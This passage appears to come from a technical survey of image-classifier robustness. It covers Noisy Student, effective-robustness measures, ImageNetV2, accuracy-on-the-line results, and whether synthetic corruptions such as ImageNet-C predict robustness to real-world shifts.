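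Noisy Student improved adversarial robustness only slightly. Under a ten-step PGD attack that could change each colour value by up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, it raised L2's accuracy from 1.1% to 4.4%. Orhan had found higher accuracies against ten-step attacks, but the two experiments are not comparable because Google's network took 800-pixel images, and larger images give an attacker more pixels to alter.

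### What noise, data and size contributed

Xie and colleagues tested the parts of their method by removing or changing one at a time. These experiments all measured ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so they explain the 88.4% result better than they explain the robustness scores.

The experiments on noise in Noisy Student used EfficientNet-B5 as both teacher and student, with no repeated rounds. Those that removed noise did so only for the unlabelled images and kept it for the labelled ones.

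| Training | With 1.3 million unlabelled images | With 130 million |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Noisy Student | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| No image distortion | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| No noise of any kind | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Noise added to the teacher as well | 83.7% | 84.4% |

With 130 million images, the method added 1.1 points, but only 0.3 without noise, so noise was responsible for most of the gain. With the smaller set, a student without noise did no better than its teacher. Adding noise to the teacher also hurt performance, presumably because its pseudo-labels got worse. The two columns have different starting points because Xie and colleagues used stronger image distortion in the larger experiment.

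The table does not show whether noise matters even more for ImageNet-C, as one might expect. Training an L2 student without noise and measuring its mCE would test this.

The evidence that Noisy Student benefits from a dataset as large as 300 million images is limited. With EfficientNet-B4 as teacher and student, accuracy was 83.2% without unlabelled images, 83.9% with about eight million and 84.0% with all 130 million. Xie and colleagues list a large amount of unlabelled data as necessary for better performance, but in this experiment the last 120 million images added only 0.1 percentage points. They suggest that a small network saturates early and that a larger one might benefit more. The other experiments give this some support, since doubling the share of unlabelled images in each training step raised L2's accuracy from 87.4% to 87.9%, while tripling it did not improve B4's.

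Larger students scored higher, but mostly because larger networks do better anyway. A B0 teacher produced a B0 student with 77.9% accuracy and a B1 student with 79.5%. But a B1 trained without a teacher already reached 79.2%, so the pseudo-labels added only 0.3 points. Among the largest models, size alone helped little. Moving from B7 to L2 without extra images added half a point, and Noisy Student then added 2.9. The most plausible explanation is that L2 was too large to train well on ImageNet's labelled images alone.

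The method probably did not need Google's private data. Xie and colleagues repeated it with YFCC100M, a public photo collection that gave them 34 million distinct images after filtering. A B7 reached 86.2%, compared with 86.4% using JFT. The method also raised a ResNet-50 from 77.6% to 78.9%, so it was not limited to EfficientNets. They report only ordinary accuracy for both experiments, so it is unclear whether the robustness gains would carry over.

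Google's researchers also said their method needed less data, with 300 million images against Facebook's 3.5 billion. The 3.5 billion figure looks wrong for the networks in the comparison. Orhan gives about one billion, and the Facebook model that held the ImageNet record of 86.4% was trained on 940 million. But only 81 million distinct Google images reached the student model, so the claim that Facebook needed about ten times as many still holds. Google's images also needed no tags.

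### Robustness scores in a company abstract

Noisy Student appears to be the first major company paper to use these tests as headline results. Its abstract reported ImageNet accuracy alongside scores on test sets that university researchers had released within the previous two years. Xie and colleagues repeated the four scores, for ImageNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, in a summary table at the front of the paper. They thanked Hendrycks and Orhan for help with the robustness evaluation.

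The row for the previous record in that table lists the best known result on each test, a common practice, and so combines scores from two Facebook models. The 86.4% on ImageNet comes from a version that other researchers had retuned for larger images. The three robustness scores come from the original network, which had an ImageNet accuracy of 85.4%.

By late 2019, the robustness tests appealed to companies because they had far more room for improvement than ImageNet did, so the same model looked like a larger advance on them. Raising ImageNet accuracy from 86.4% to 88.4% reduced the number of errors by about 15%, while errors on ImageNet-A fell by 58% and the flip rate on ImageNet-P fell by more than half. Later company models raised the standard for a good score, and 83.7% on ImageNet-A is now mainly of historical interest.

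The meaning of "robustness" also broadened. Xie and colleagues counted ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P as robustness tests because their images differ from the training images, but counted ImageNet-A because its images are much harder. By the second criterion, any model that gets better at recognising difficult images becomes more robust, even if its accuracy drops just as much when conditions change.

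## Effective robustness: separating robustness from accuracy

Noisy Student became more accurate on both ordinary and shifted images. In 2020, Taori and colleagues proposed a way to separate robustness from general accuracy in such cases. They start with two hypothetical classifiers. The first gets 80% of ordinary test images right and 75% of a shifted test set, while the second gets 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points and the first's by only five, so they would call the first more robust.

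The drop in accuracy can be misleading by itself, because a classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy and so gets a perfect relative mCE. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each classifier with ordinary classifiers that are equally accurate on unshifted images.

### How the measure works

Picture a chart with one point per classifier, with accuracy on the ordinary test on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the shifted test on the vertical axis. If the points for ordinary classifiers fall close to a line, the line gives the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is the distance of a classifier above or below that expectation:

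$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the baseline function that the line represents. Taori and colleagues fit β only to standard models, which used no special robustness technique and trained on just the usual ImageNet training set.

They draw the line on logit-scaled axes. The logit of an accuracy *x* is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, ln(*x*/(1−*x*)). On this scale, going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, counts for almost four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. The baseline is a straight line in these units, converted back to a percentage:

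$$\beta(x)=\mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b\big)$$

The slope *w* and the intercept *b* come from ordinary linear regression.

Suppose standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy typically score 68% on the shifted test, and those with 90% typically score 80%. The first imaginary classifier then has an effective robustness of +7 points, and the second has −4 points. The same line predicts about 88% for a model with 95% ordinary accuracy. The expected drop shrinks from 12 points to 10 and then 7 as ordinary accuracy rises, so a smaller drop does not by itself show robustness.

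Effective robustness can still reward a harmful change. If a training method lowers accuracy on both tests, but lowers it less than expected on the shifted one, ρ goes up while the classifier gets worse at everything. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which compares a model *f′* that had the treatment with the same model *f* without it:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

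They regard a technique as useful only if both numbers are positive.

### ImageNetV2 and its missing points

The main shifted test in their study is ImageNetV2, which Benjamin Recht and colleagues built for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by following ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images, though it should have stayed about the same if the procedure had been reproduced perfectly.

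Logan Engstrom and colleagues replied in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that most of the drop came from how Recht's group had matched the two sets for difficulty. The group had asked crowd workers whether each image matched its label, then chosen new images with the same levels of agreement as the old ones. But a handful of votes per image gives only a rough estimate of true agreement. If the new candidates are worse on average, many of those with high recorded agreement got it by chance. The new set then ends up harder than the old one, even though the recorded figures match. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained.

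The correction matters less for effective robustness than for the raw drop, because every model is tested on the same harder pictures and the baseline already accounts for the added difficulty. But it weakens the idea that a perfectly robust classifier should score equally well on both sets. Taori and colleagues defend that idea by citing an experiment in which people did about equally well on the two. If Engstrom's group is right, though, part of the remaining gap exists because the pictures are harder, and robustness techniques should not be expected to remove that part.

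### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 conditions, collecting about a billion predictions. They list 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness technique and 30 trained on substantially more data, which adds up to 194, not 204. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and two sets of video frames. For tests that cover only some of ImageNet's classes, they computed ordinary accuracy on those classes only.

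Ordinary accuracy predicted shifted accuracy very well. The r² of the fit, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on the line, rounded to 1.00 for ImageNetV2. It was 0.95 for ObjectNet and for one set of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 for the other set of video frames, YTBB-Robust, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. ImageNet-A needed a line in two pieces because the way its images were filtered bends the trend at ResNet-50.

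Most robustness techniques left models on or near the line for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Most of the high-accuracy models above the line had trained on more data, but the table shows that the effect of extra data was uneven.

| Model | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | ImageNet and Google's JFT | 88.3% | +1.11 |
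| Largest Instagram ResNeXt-101 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 85.4% | +1.26 |
| Wide ResNet-152 (BiT) | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 85.2% | −0.31 |
| ResNet-101 | JFT, 300 million images | 79.2% | −0.23 |
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | +2.09 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −0.77 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 69.8% | +1.01 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 47.9% | +1.35 |

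Noisy Student lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, while the line predicted a loss of 8.6 for a model of its accuracy. That 1.1-point difference is small given the enormous amount of extra data, and it is not far outside the variation among ordinary networks. The study's four ResNet-50s with standard training range from −0.77 to +0.31 in effective robustness. GoogLeNet, an old network trained without extra data, has almost as much effective robustness as Noisy Student. The two results are not equivalent, because a point means more at 88% accuracy, where few errors are left to remove. But differences of about one point on this test are weak evidence about any single model.

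The amount of training data does not explain which models rise above the line. The ResNet-101 trained on 300 million JFT images shows no gain, although Noisy Student drew on the same collection. All five BiT models in the study, which Google pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fall below the line, while a ResNet-152 trained on about half of ImageNet-21K's classes has one of the highest scores. However, that ResNet-152 is 2.1 points less accurate on ordinary images than a standard ResNet-152, which has an accuracy of 78.3% and an effective robustness of +0.27. The lower accuracy probably cancels its advantage on ImageNetV2. This comparison is rough because the two networks come from different developers.

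The last row of the table shows why relative robustness is necessary. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has higher effective robustness than Noisy Student, but it misclassifies more than half of ordinary ImageNet pictures, and its accuracy on ImageNetV2 is too low to recommend it.

The two measures also give different results on video. Taori and colleagues compared accuracy on one frame with accuracy on the worst of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +4.9 on YTBB-Robust, but the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7. Adversarial training had made predictions steadier from frame to frame, yet a ResNet-50 without it was usually still more accurate on the worst frames. Among models trained on more data, only Noisy Student combined high accuracy with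 substantial effective robustness on these datasets, at +2.4 and +7.4.

### Larger gains on renditions

Effective robustness reached far higher values on ImageNet-R than on ImageNetV2. Models with extra training data were up to 29.1 points above the line, though several pretrained on ImageNet-21K or the YFCC photo collection were close to it or below. Taori and colleagues did not know how many renditions the Instagram and JFT collections contain, so the best models may simply have seen such pictures in training.

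Some techniques also improved effective robustness on ImageNet-R without extra data. DeepAugment combined with AugMix brought a ResNet-50 10.2 points above the line and a ResNeXt-101 11.2 points above it, but on ImageNetV2 both models were within 0.3 points of the line. An adversarially trained network with denoising layers had an effective robustness of +22.7 on ImageNet-R and a relative robustness of +5.7. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 did worse on renditions than one trained normally, so the benefit seems to depend on the network or the details of training.

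In their main results, Taori and colleagues concluded that current techniques offered "little to no improvement" on natural shifts. That conclusion fits ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet but is too strong for ImageNet-R, which they added to the study later. Effective robustness is specific to a particular shift, and a good value on one test is only weak evidence of a good value on another.

### Training on less data

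Taori and colleagues examined the role of data more directly by training models on subsets of ImageNet. In one experiment they kept between a half and a thirty-second of the images. In another they kept every image from only 500, 250 or 125 classes, then tested all the models on the same 125 classes. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the models moved down along the line instead of falling below it.

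More pictures of the same kind therefore seem to improve accuracy without improving effective robustness. The experiment did not test whether different kinds of pictures would help, since a random half of ImageNet has the same mixture of sources as the whole. Taori and colleagues also suggest that extra data might help only once accuracy on ordinary images is nearly saturated, which they could not test by making ImageNet smaller.

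### Does the line hold elsewhere?

Effective robustness is meaningful only if standard models follow a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines across several tasks in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 trained models. Many of their tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They scaled the axes with the probit function, which has nearly the same shape as the logit.

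| Ordinary test | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a reproduction | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras at new locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 0.536 | 63 |

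On CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours and logistic regression fell on the same line as modern networks. Changing a network's size, training length or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. These results agree with the experiments on smaller parts of ImageNet and suggest that the line is not specific to one family of networks.

But this linear relationship does not hold for every dataset. Miller and colleagues tested models on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, using slides from a hospital that had contributed no training images. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Without a consistent trend, there is no sensible baseline for measuring effective robustness, and accuracy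 at the familiar hospitals is almost no help in choosing a model. This exception matters because medical imaging is one of the standard arguments for studying robustness.

Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern, with an R² of only 0.44. The trend was more regular on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C for every corruption type, and Miller and colleagues left open why. This is another reason not to use CIFAR-10-C as a substitute for ImageNet-C.

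### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model that yields a line. Each example is a point *x* in *d* dimensions and belongs to one of two classes, *y* = +1 or *y* = −1. The points of each class form a round Gaussian cloud centred at *yμ*, with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of $\theta^{\top}x$, and its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}_1=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^{\top}\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

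where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Now let the shift rescale the centre by *a*, push it a distance *b* in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by *c*. Putting the new centre and spread into the same formula, and applying the inverse of Φ (the probit) to both accuracies, gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)=\frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)+\frac{b}{c\,\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

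The first term is a straight line with slope *a/c*, the same for every classifier. The second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term is close to zero and all classifiers fall near the line.

Real photographs do not follow the spherical Gaussian distributions the model assumes, and the proof covers only linear classifiers. The model is still useful because it suggests how a classifier could leave the line. If the pretraining data contain information about the shift, the weights are no longer independent of Δ, and the classifier can end up above the line. This plausibly describes a network pretrained on drawings and then tested on them. If someone chooses the shift with knowledge of the classifiers, the relationship between the two accuracies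 can become highly irregular. ImageNet-A resembles this case because its photographs were selected from those that ResNet-50 misclassified.

The model also predicts a line when the noise has the same covariance as the data, meaning it varies in the same directions and proportions. When Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, replacing ordinary Gaussian noise with noise that matched the covariance of the images raised R² from 0.44 to 0.93.

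*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features can make ordinary accuracy negatively correlated with accuracy on shifted data. Choosing the model with the best ordinary accuracy would then tend to select one that does worse on shifted data.

Before researchers report effective robustness on a new shift, they therefore need to check that networks' accuracy on the shifted images is linearly related to their accuracy on the ordinary ones. They can do this directly if they have labels for the shifted images. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a check that doesn't need those labels, based on how often pairs of networks give the same answer. If agreement on the shifted images is linearly related to agreement on the ordinary ones, accuracy usually is too.

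### Models with different training data

Taori and colleagues' measure uses ImageNet as the familiar test for every model. That is reasonable for models trained on ImageNet, but less so for CLIP, which can classify ImageNet pictures without being trained on ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that the choice of familiar test can reverse the result.

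One study compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on 15 million captioned pictures from YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. At the same ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly scored higher on ImageNetV2, so they looked more robust. A second reference test used YFCC pictures held out of training and labelled automatically by matching captions to class names. When models were compared at the same accuracy on this test instead, the ImageNet models looked more robust.

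Both results occur because a model does relatively badly on a reference test that does not match its training data. The baseline then predicts a low score on the shifted test, which the model easily beats.

Shi and colleagues propose using both reference tests at once. Their baseline is a plane instead of a line:

$$\beta(x,y)=\mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b\big)$$

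Here *x* and *y* are a model's accuracies on the two reference tests. The plane was fitted to models trained on each dataset separately and on mixtures of the two. The table gives average effective robustness, in percentage points, over four shifted tests (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet). LAION is another collection of captioned web images.

| Comparison | Models | ImageNet as the only reference | Both references |
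|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and LAION | Trained on ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | Trained on LAION | +5.96 | −0.00 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | Trained on ImageNet | −1.57 | +0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | Trained on YFCC | +2.59 | +0.77 |

Average effective robustness across all models is almost automatically near zero, because regression balances errors above and below the fit, so the difference between groups matters more. LAION models led ImageNet models by 11 points with one reference test and by almost nothing with two. Adding a second predictor always improves a fit somewhat, but on ImageNet-R, R² in the LAION comparison rose from 0.216 to 0.982 across 107 models, an increase too large to dismiss on those grounds.

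The plane also worked fairly well on models not used to fit it. Larger CLIP models trained on LAION by the OpenCLIP project were on average 22.6 points above the line with one reference test, but only 1.3 points above the plane with two. On ImageNet-R, their advantage fell from 39.8 points to 7.5. Models produced by WiSE-FT, which averages a CLIP model's weights from before and after further training on ImageNet, were still 4.7 points above the plane on average. Shi and colleagues hesitate to call this robustness, because the training distribution of such an averaged model is unclear.

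Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP-like models do not have better effective robustness than standard classifiers. This convincingly corrects earlier comparisons, but it is easy to misread, because a LAION model may still recognise far more sketches than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. The new measure attributes that advantage to being good at LAION-style pictures, but the advantage is just as useful to someone who needs to classify sketches. If LAION contains many sketches, controlling for LAION accuracy may also remove part of the ability that the shifted test was meant to measure. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that such tests may no longer be unfamiliar to models with very large training sets.

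Not all researchers have adopted the two-reference version. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) note that no model is significantly more robust than the others when YFCC is added to ImageNet as a reference, but they use only ImageNet because the differences between models are clear with that reference alone. They report effective robustness and a simpler measure, the share of ImageNet accuracy that a model keeps on the shifted tests, and find that both lead to similar conclusions about CLIP.

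That simpler figure does not always agree with effective robustness. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) calls a model robust if it has high ImageNet accuracy and keeps at least 90% of it under a shift. Noisy Student is above the line on ImageNetV2 but fails this test on natural shifts, where it keeps only about 81%. One of OpenAI's larger CLIP models passes on natural shifts with 94% but keeps only 68% on artificial shifts, where no model passed. A fixed threshold is easier to understand than a fitted baseline and does not depend on which other models are in the study, but it does not account for the expected drop shrinking as accuracy rises.

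The two-reference method also requires researchers to know what each model trained on, so that they can build a matching test. OpenAI has not released the training images for its original CLIP models, which made the question important, so researchers cannot apply the method to them directly.

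## Whether simulated corruptions predict robustness to real ones

Taking and labelling photographs with real corruptions is expensive, while a program can corrupt an already labelled test set for almost nothing. ImageNet-C is therefore most valuable if its scores predict how classifiers handle real blur, snow and noise. Taori and colleagues found little connection between robustness to simulated corruptions and robustness to most natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues tested some of the same techniques and reported a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do, because the two groups used different measures and different natural shifts.

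### Weak correlations with natural shifts

Taori and colleagues calculated each model's effective robustness to corrupted images and to natural shifts. Effective robustness is accuracy beyond what a model's accuracy on the standard test set predicts. They left out the standard models, which lie close to the baseline by construction, and correlated the two measures across the remaining models. A correlation of 1 would mean that robustness to corruptions perfectly predicts robustness to the natural shift, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

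| Natural shift | Correlation with image corruptions | Correlation with adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

They concluded that averaging many corruptions does not give a general measure of robustness. They acknowledged that particular corruptions might still predict particular natural shifts, and warned against taking their results as a reason to stop studying corruptions.

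Some corruptions predicted robustness better than the average. Effective robustness to brightness changes had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, compared with 0.08 for Gaussian noise. But training on brightness changes did not make models substantially more robust on ImageNetV2, so the correlation probably has some other cause.

Taori and colleagues' strongest argument for controlling for ordinary accuracy comes from video. Keren Gu and colleagues had reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on colour corruptions and robustness across video frames. After adjusting for ordinary accuracy, Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5. More accurate models do better on both tests, which can produce a high correlation even if resistance to colour changes does not improve robustness on video. The two groups also prepared their videos differently,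 so the adjustment may not explain the whole difference. One network trained on saturation changes lost only one point of accuracy when saturation changed, while an ordinary network lost 12, but across neighbouring video frames they lost 18 and 19 points respectively.

Single video frames are an exception, with higher correlations that Taori and colleagues did not explain. Video frames often have compression damage and slight blur, so they may resemble ImageNet-C more than the other natural sets do. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG compression raised its accuracy on YTBB-Robust frames by 6.3 points, which fits this explanation.

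### Real Blurry Images

Hendrycks and colleagues were replying to an early version of this argument, which Taori's group had posted in late 2019. For a more direct test, they searched Flickr for ImageNet class names with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. They compared error on this set, Real Blurry Images, with average error on ImageNet-C's four blur types.

| Classifier | Error on simulated blur | Error on real blur |
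|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% |
| + speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| + self-attention (CBAM) | 62% | 56.5% |
| + artistic style transfer | 61% | 56.7% |
| + ImageNet-21K pretraining | 59% | 54.8% |
| + DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| + AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| + adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 58% | 54.3% |

Every method that reduced error on simulated blur also reduced it on real blur, and adversarial training increased both. Across the ten classifiers, the correlation between error on simulated blur and error on real blur is about 0.87. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-C is a "controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". They added that this was to be expected, since computer vision researchers had used synthetic corruptions in place of real ones for decades.

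These are raw error rates, so Taori and colleagues could object that more accurate classifiers do better on all kinds of images. That may partly explain the results for ResNet-152 and for pretraining, both of which also reduced error on clean images. But it cannot explain the best result in the table, where DeepAugment combined with AugMix cut ResNet-50's error on real blur by seven percentage points while raising its error on clean ImageNet images from 23.9% to 24.2%.

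However, the simulated test exaggerated the improvement. The same combination cut error on simulated blur by 20 points, almost three times as much as on real blur. The exaggeration was larger for augmentation than for some other methods. AugMix beat ResNet-152 by four points on simulated blur, but the two were practically tied on real blur.

The set also covers only one kind of damage and has only 1,000 photographs. The sampling error on each figure is about 1.6 points, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence. Without sharp versions of the same photographs, nobody can tell how many of the errors come from the blur and how many from difficult objects.

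### Different measures, different shifts

The two groups' results are compatible because a network that copes well with blur has no obvious reason to do better on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues built that set to resemble the original ImageNet, without any particular kind of damage. The correlation of 0.24 is good evidence against treating ImageNet-C as a measure of general robustness, but it has little bearing on how well simulated blur predicts performance on real blur. Real Blurry Images supports using simulated blur as a proxy for real blur, but not for a change of country or viewpoint. Augmentation did little to help with such changes in Hendrycks and colleagues' own tests on shopfronts and clothes.

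ImageNet-R is an intermediate case, since renditions change textures and fine detail, as some corruptions do, but also shapes and backgrounds. In the final version of their paper, Taori and colleagues partly conceded that augmentation can help on ImageNet-R. DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of up to 11.2 points there, compared with up to 29.1 for models trained on more data. Among models with robustness techniques other than adversarial training, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with robustness on ImageNet-R, against 0.35 among all the non-standard models. But DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

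The choice of measure can change the result even for the same natural shifts. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, defined robustness on ImageNet-C and the natural sets as the plain drop in accuracy from ordinary images. By that measure, ImageNet-C correlated above 0.8 with ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the two sets where Taori and colleagues had found almost no correlation. Its correlations with ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were all below 0.65.

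The high correlations are probably due in large part to general accuracy, because the expected drop in accuracy shrinks as a model improves. Laugros and colleagues recognised that the comparison requires models with similar ordinary accuracy, and wrote that theirs met this condition. But their models ranged from ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt pretrained on Instagram pictures, and the ordinary accuracy of these two differs by more than ten points.

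Their other experiments are more informative about how to choose corruptions. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, according to how much training on one helped with another. Models' accuracy drops on two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions shared a category and 0.10 when they didn't. They then assembled thousands of small benchmarks at random and compared each with the five natural sets. Benchmarks of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.668 when they covered two categories and 0.716 when they covered all six. Overrepresenting some categories reduced the correlation, from 0.740 to 0.680 in the most unbalanced benchmarks of twelve corruptions.

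This supports their earlier complaint that ImageNet-C has too many noises and blurs. A better selection helped only modestly, though. Their largest balanced benchmarks reached 0.748, compared with about 0.70 at best for ImageNet-C.

### Augmentations that resemble the test

Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that AugMix and DeepAugment do not use any of ImageNet-C's corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie argued in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) that leaving out the exact corruptions is not enough. For example, AugMix can overlay several shifted copies of a picture, which looks much like motion blur.

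The three Facebook researchers measured this resemblance with a network trained without special augmentation. To describe an alteration *t*, such as a particular blur, they applied it to a sample of images and averaged the change in the network's last layer of features, which gives a vector *f(t)*. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

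where *A* is a large sample of the alterations that the method produces, and the second term is the average vector for the corruption. The formula takes the closest alteration instead of the average one because a few similar examples are enough. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had that noise.

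Mintun and colleagues then trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, error tended to be lower when the distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

If much of the improvement comes from augmentations resembling the test corruptions, augmentation should help less with unfamiliar corruptions. To test this, they made 30 new corruptions and selected the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C by their measure, including plasma patterns, checkerboards, sparkles and ripples. They set the severities of the new set, ImageNet-C̄, so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 would be about as accurate on it as on ImageNet-C, and fixed the selection before looking at how any augmentation method scored.

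| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C̄ error | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Artistic style transfer | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Learned noise (ANT) | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
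| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

All seven augmentation methods had higher error on the new set than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, lost nearly all of its advantage. It did as well as AugMix on ImageNet-C, but AugMix was four points better on the new set. DeepAugment with AugMix kept a little over half of its gain. The gains for ANT and the two DeepAugment models are approximate because Mintun and colleagues used published models with different training settings.

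Five models that did not depend mainly on augmentation showed no such pattern. An Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt went from 38.1% to 39.2%, a small Noisy Student model barely changed, and the other three did 2 to 3.5 points better on the new set. The new corruptions are therefore unlikely to be simply harder.

Resemblance to the original corruptions may not explain the whole decline. Researchers promoted these methods partly because they scored well on ImageNet-C, and methods selected this way normally do somewhat worse on a new test. Style transfer also did worse on the new set, even though repainted pictures do not look like any of the original corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggested that style transfer mainly helps with damage to fine detail, which is less common in the new set.

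The new average also depends heavily on a few corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix cut error by 31 points on one type of patterned noise but by only about two on inverse sparkles. Without two of the ten types, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been almost no better than ordinary training. The new set is as synthetic as ImageNet-C and no better a measure of general robustness. It is useful mainly for checking whether an improvement extends beyond ImageNet-C.

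Mintun and colleagues recommended treating corruptions as data and holding some types back for a final test. ImageNet-C's four extra types were meant for tuning, but they are too similar to the scored types to reveal overfitting. Mintun and colleagues also thought that robustness to a simulated corruption should carry over to real images that resemble it, which could explain the dispute over natural shifts.

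### Real weather and real cameras

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They used segmentation models, which assign a label such as road or pedestrian to every pixel, all trained on the street scenes of Cityscapes. They applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, at the middle severity, to Cityscapes test images and compared the models' scores on these with their scores on ACDC, which contains real driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

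| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions in ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

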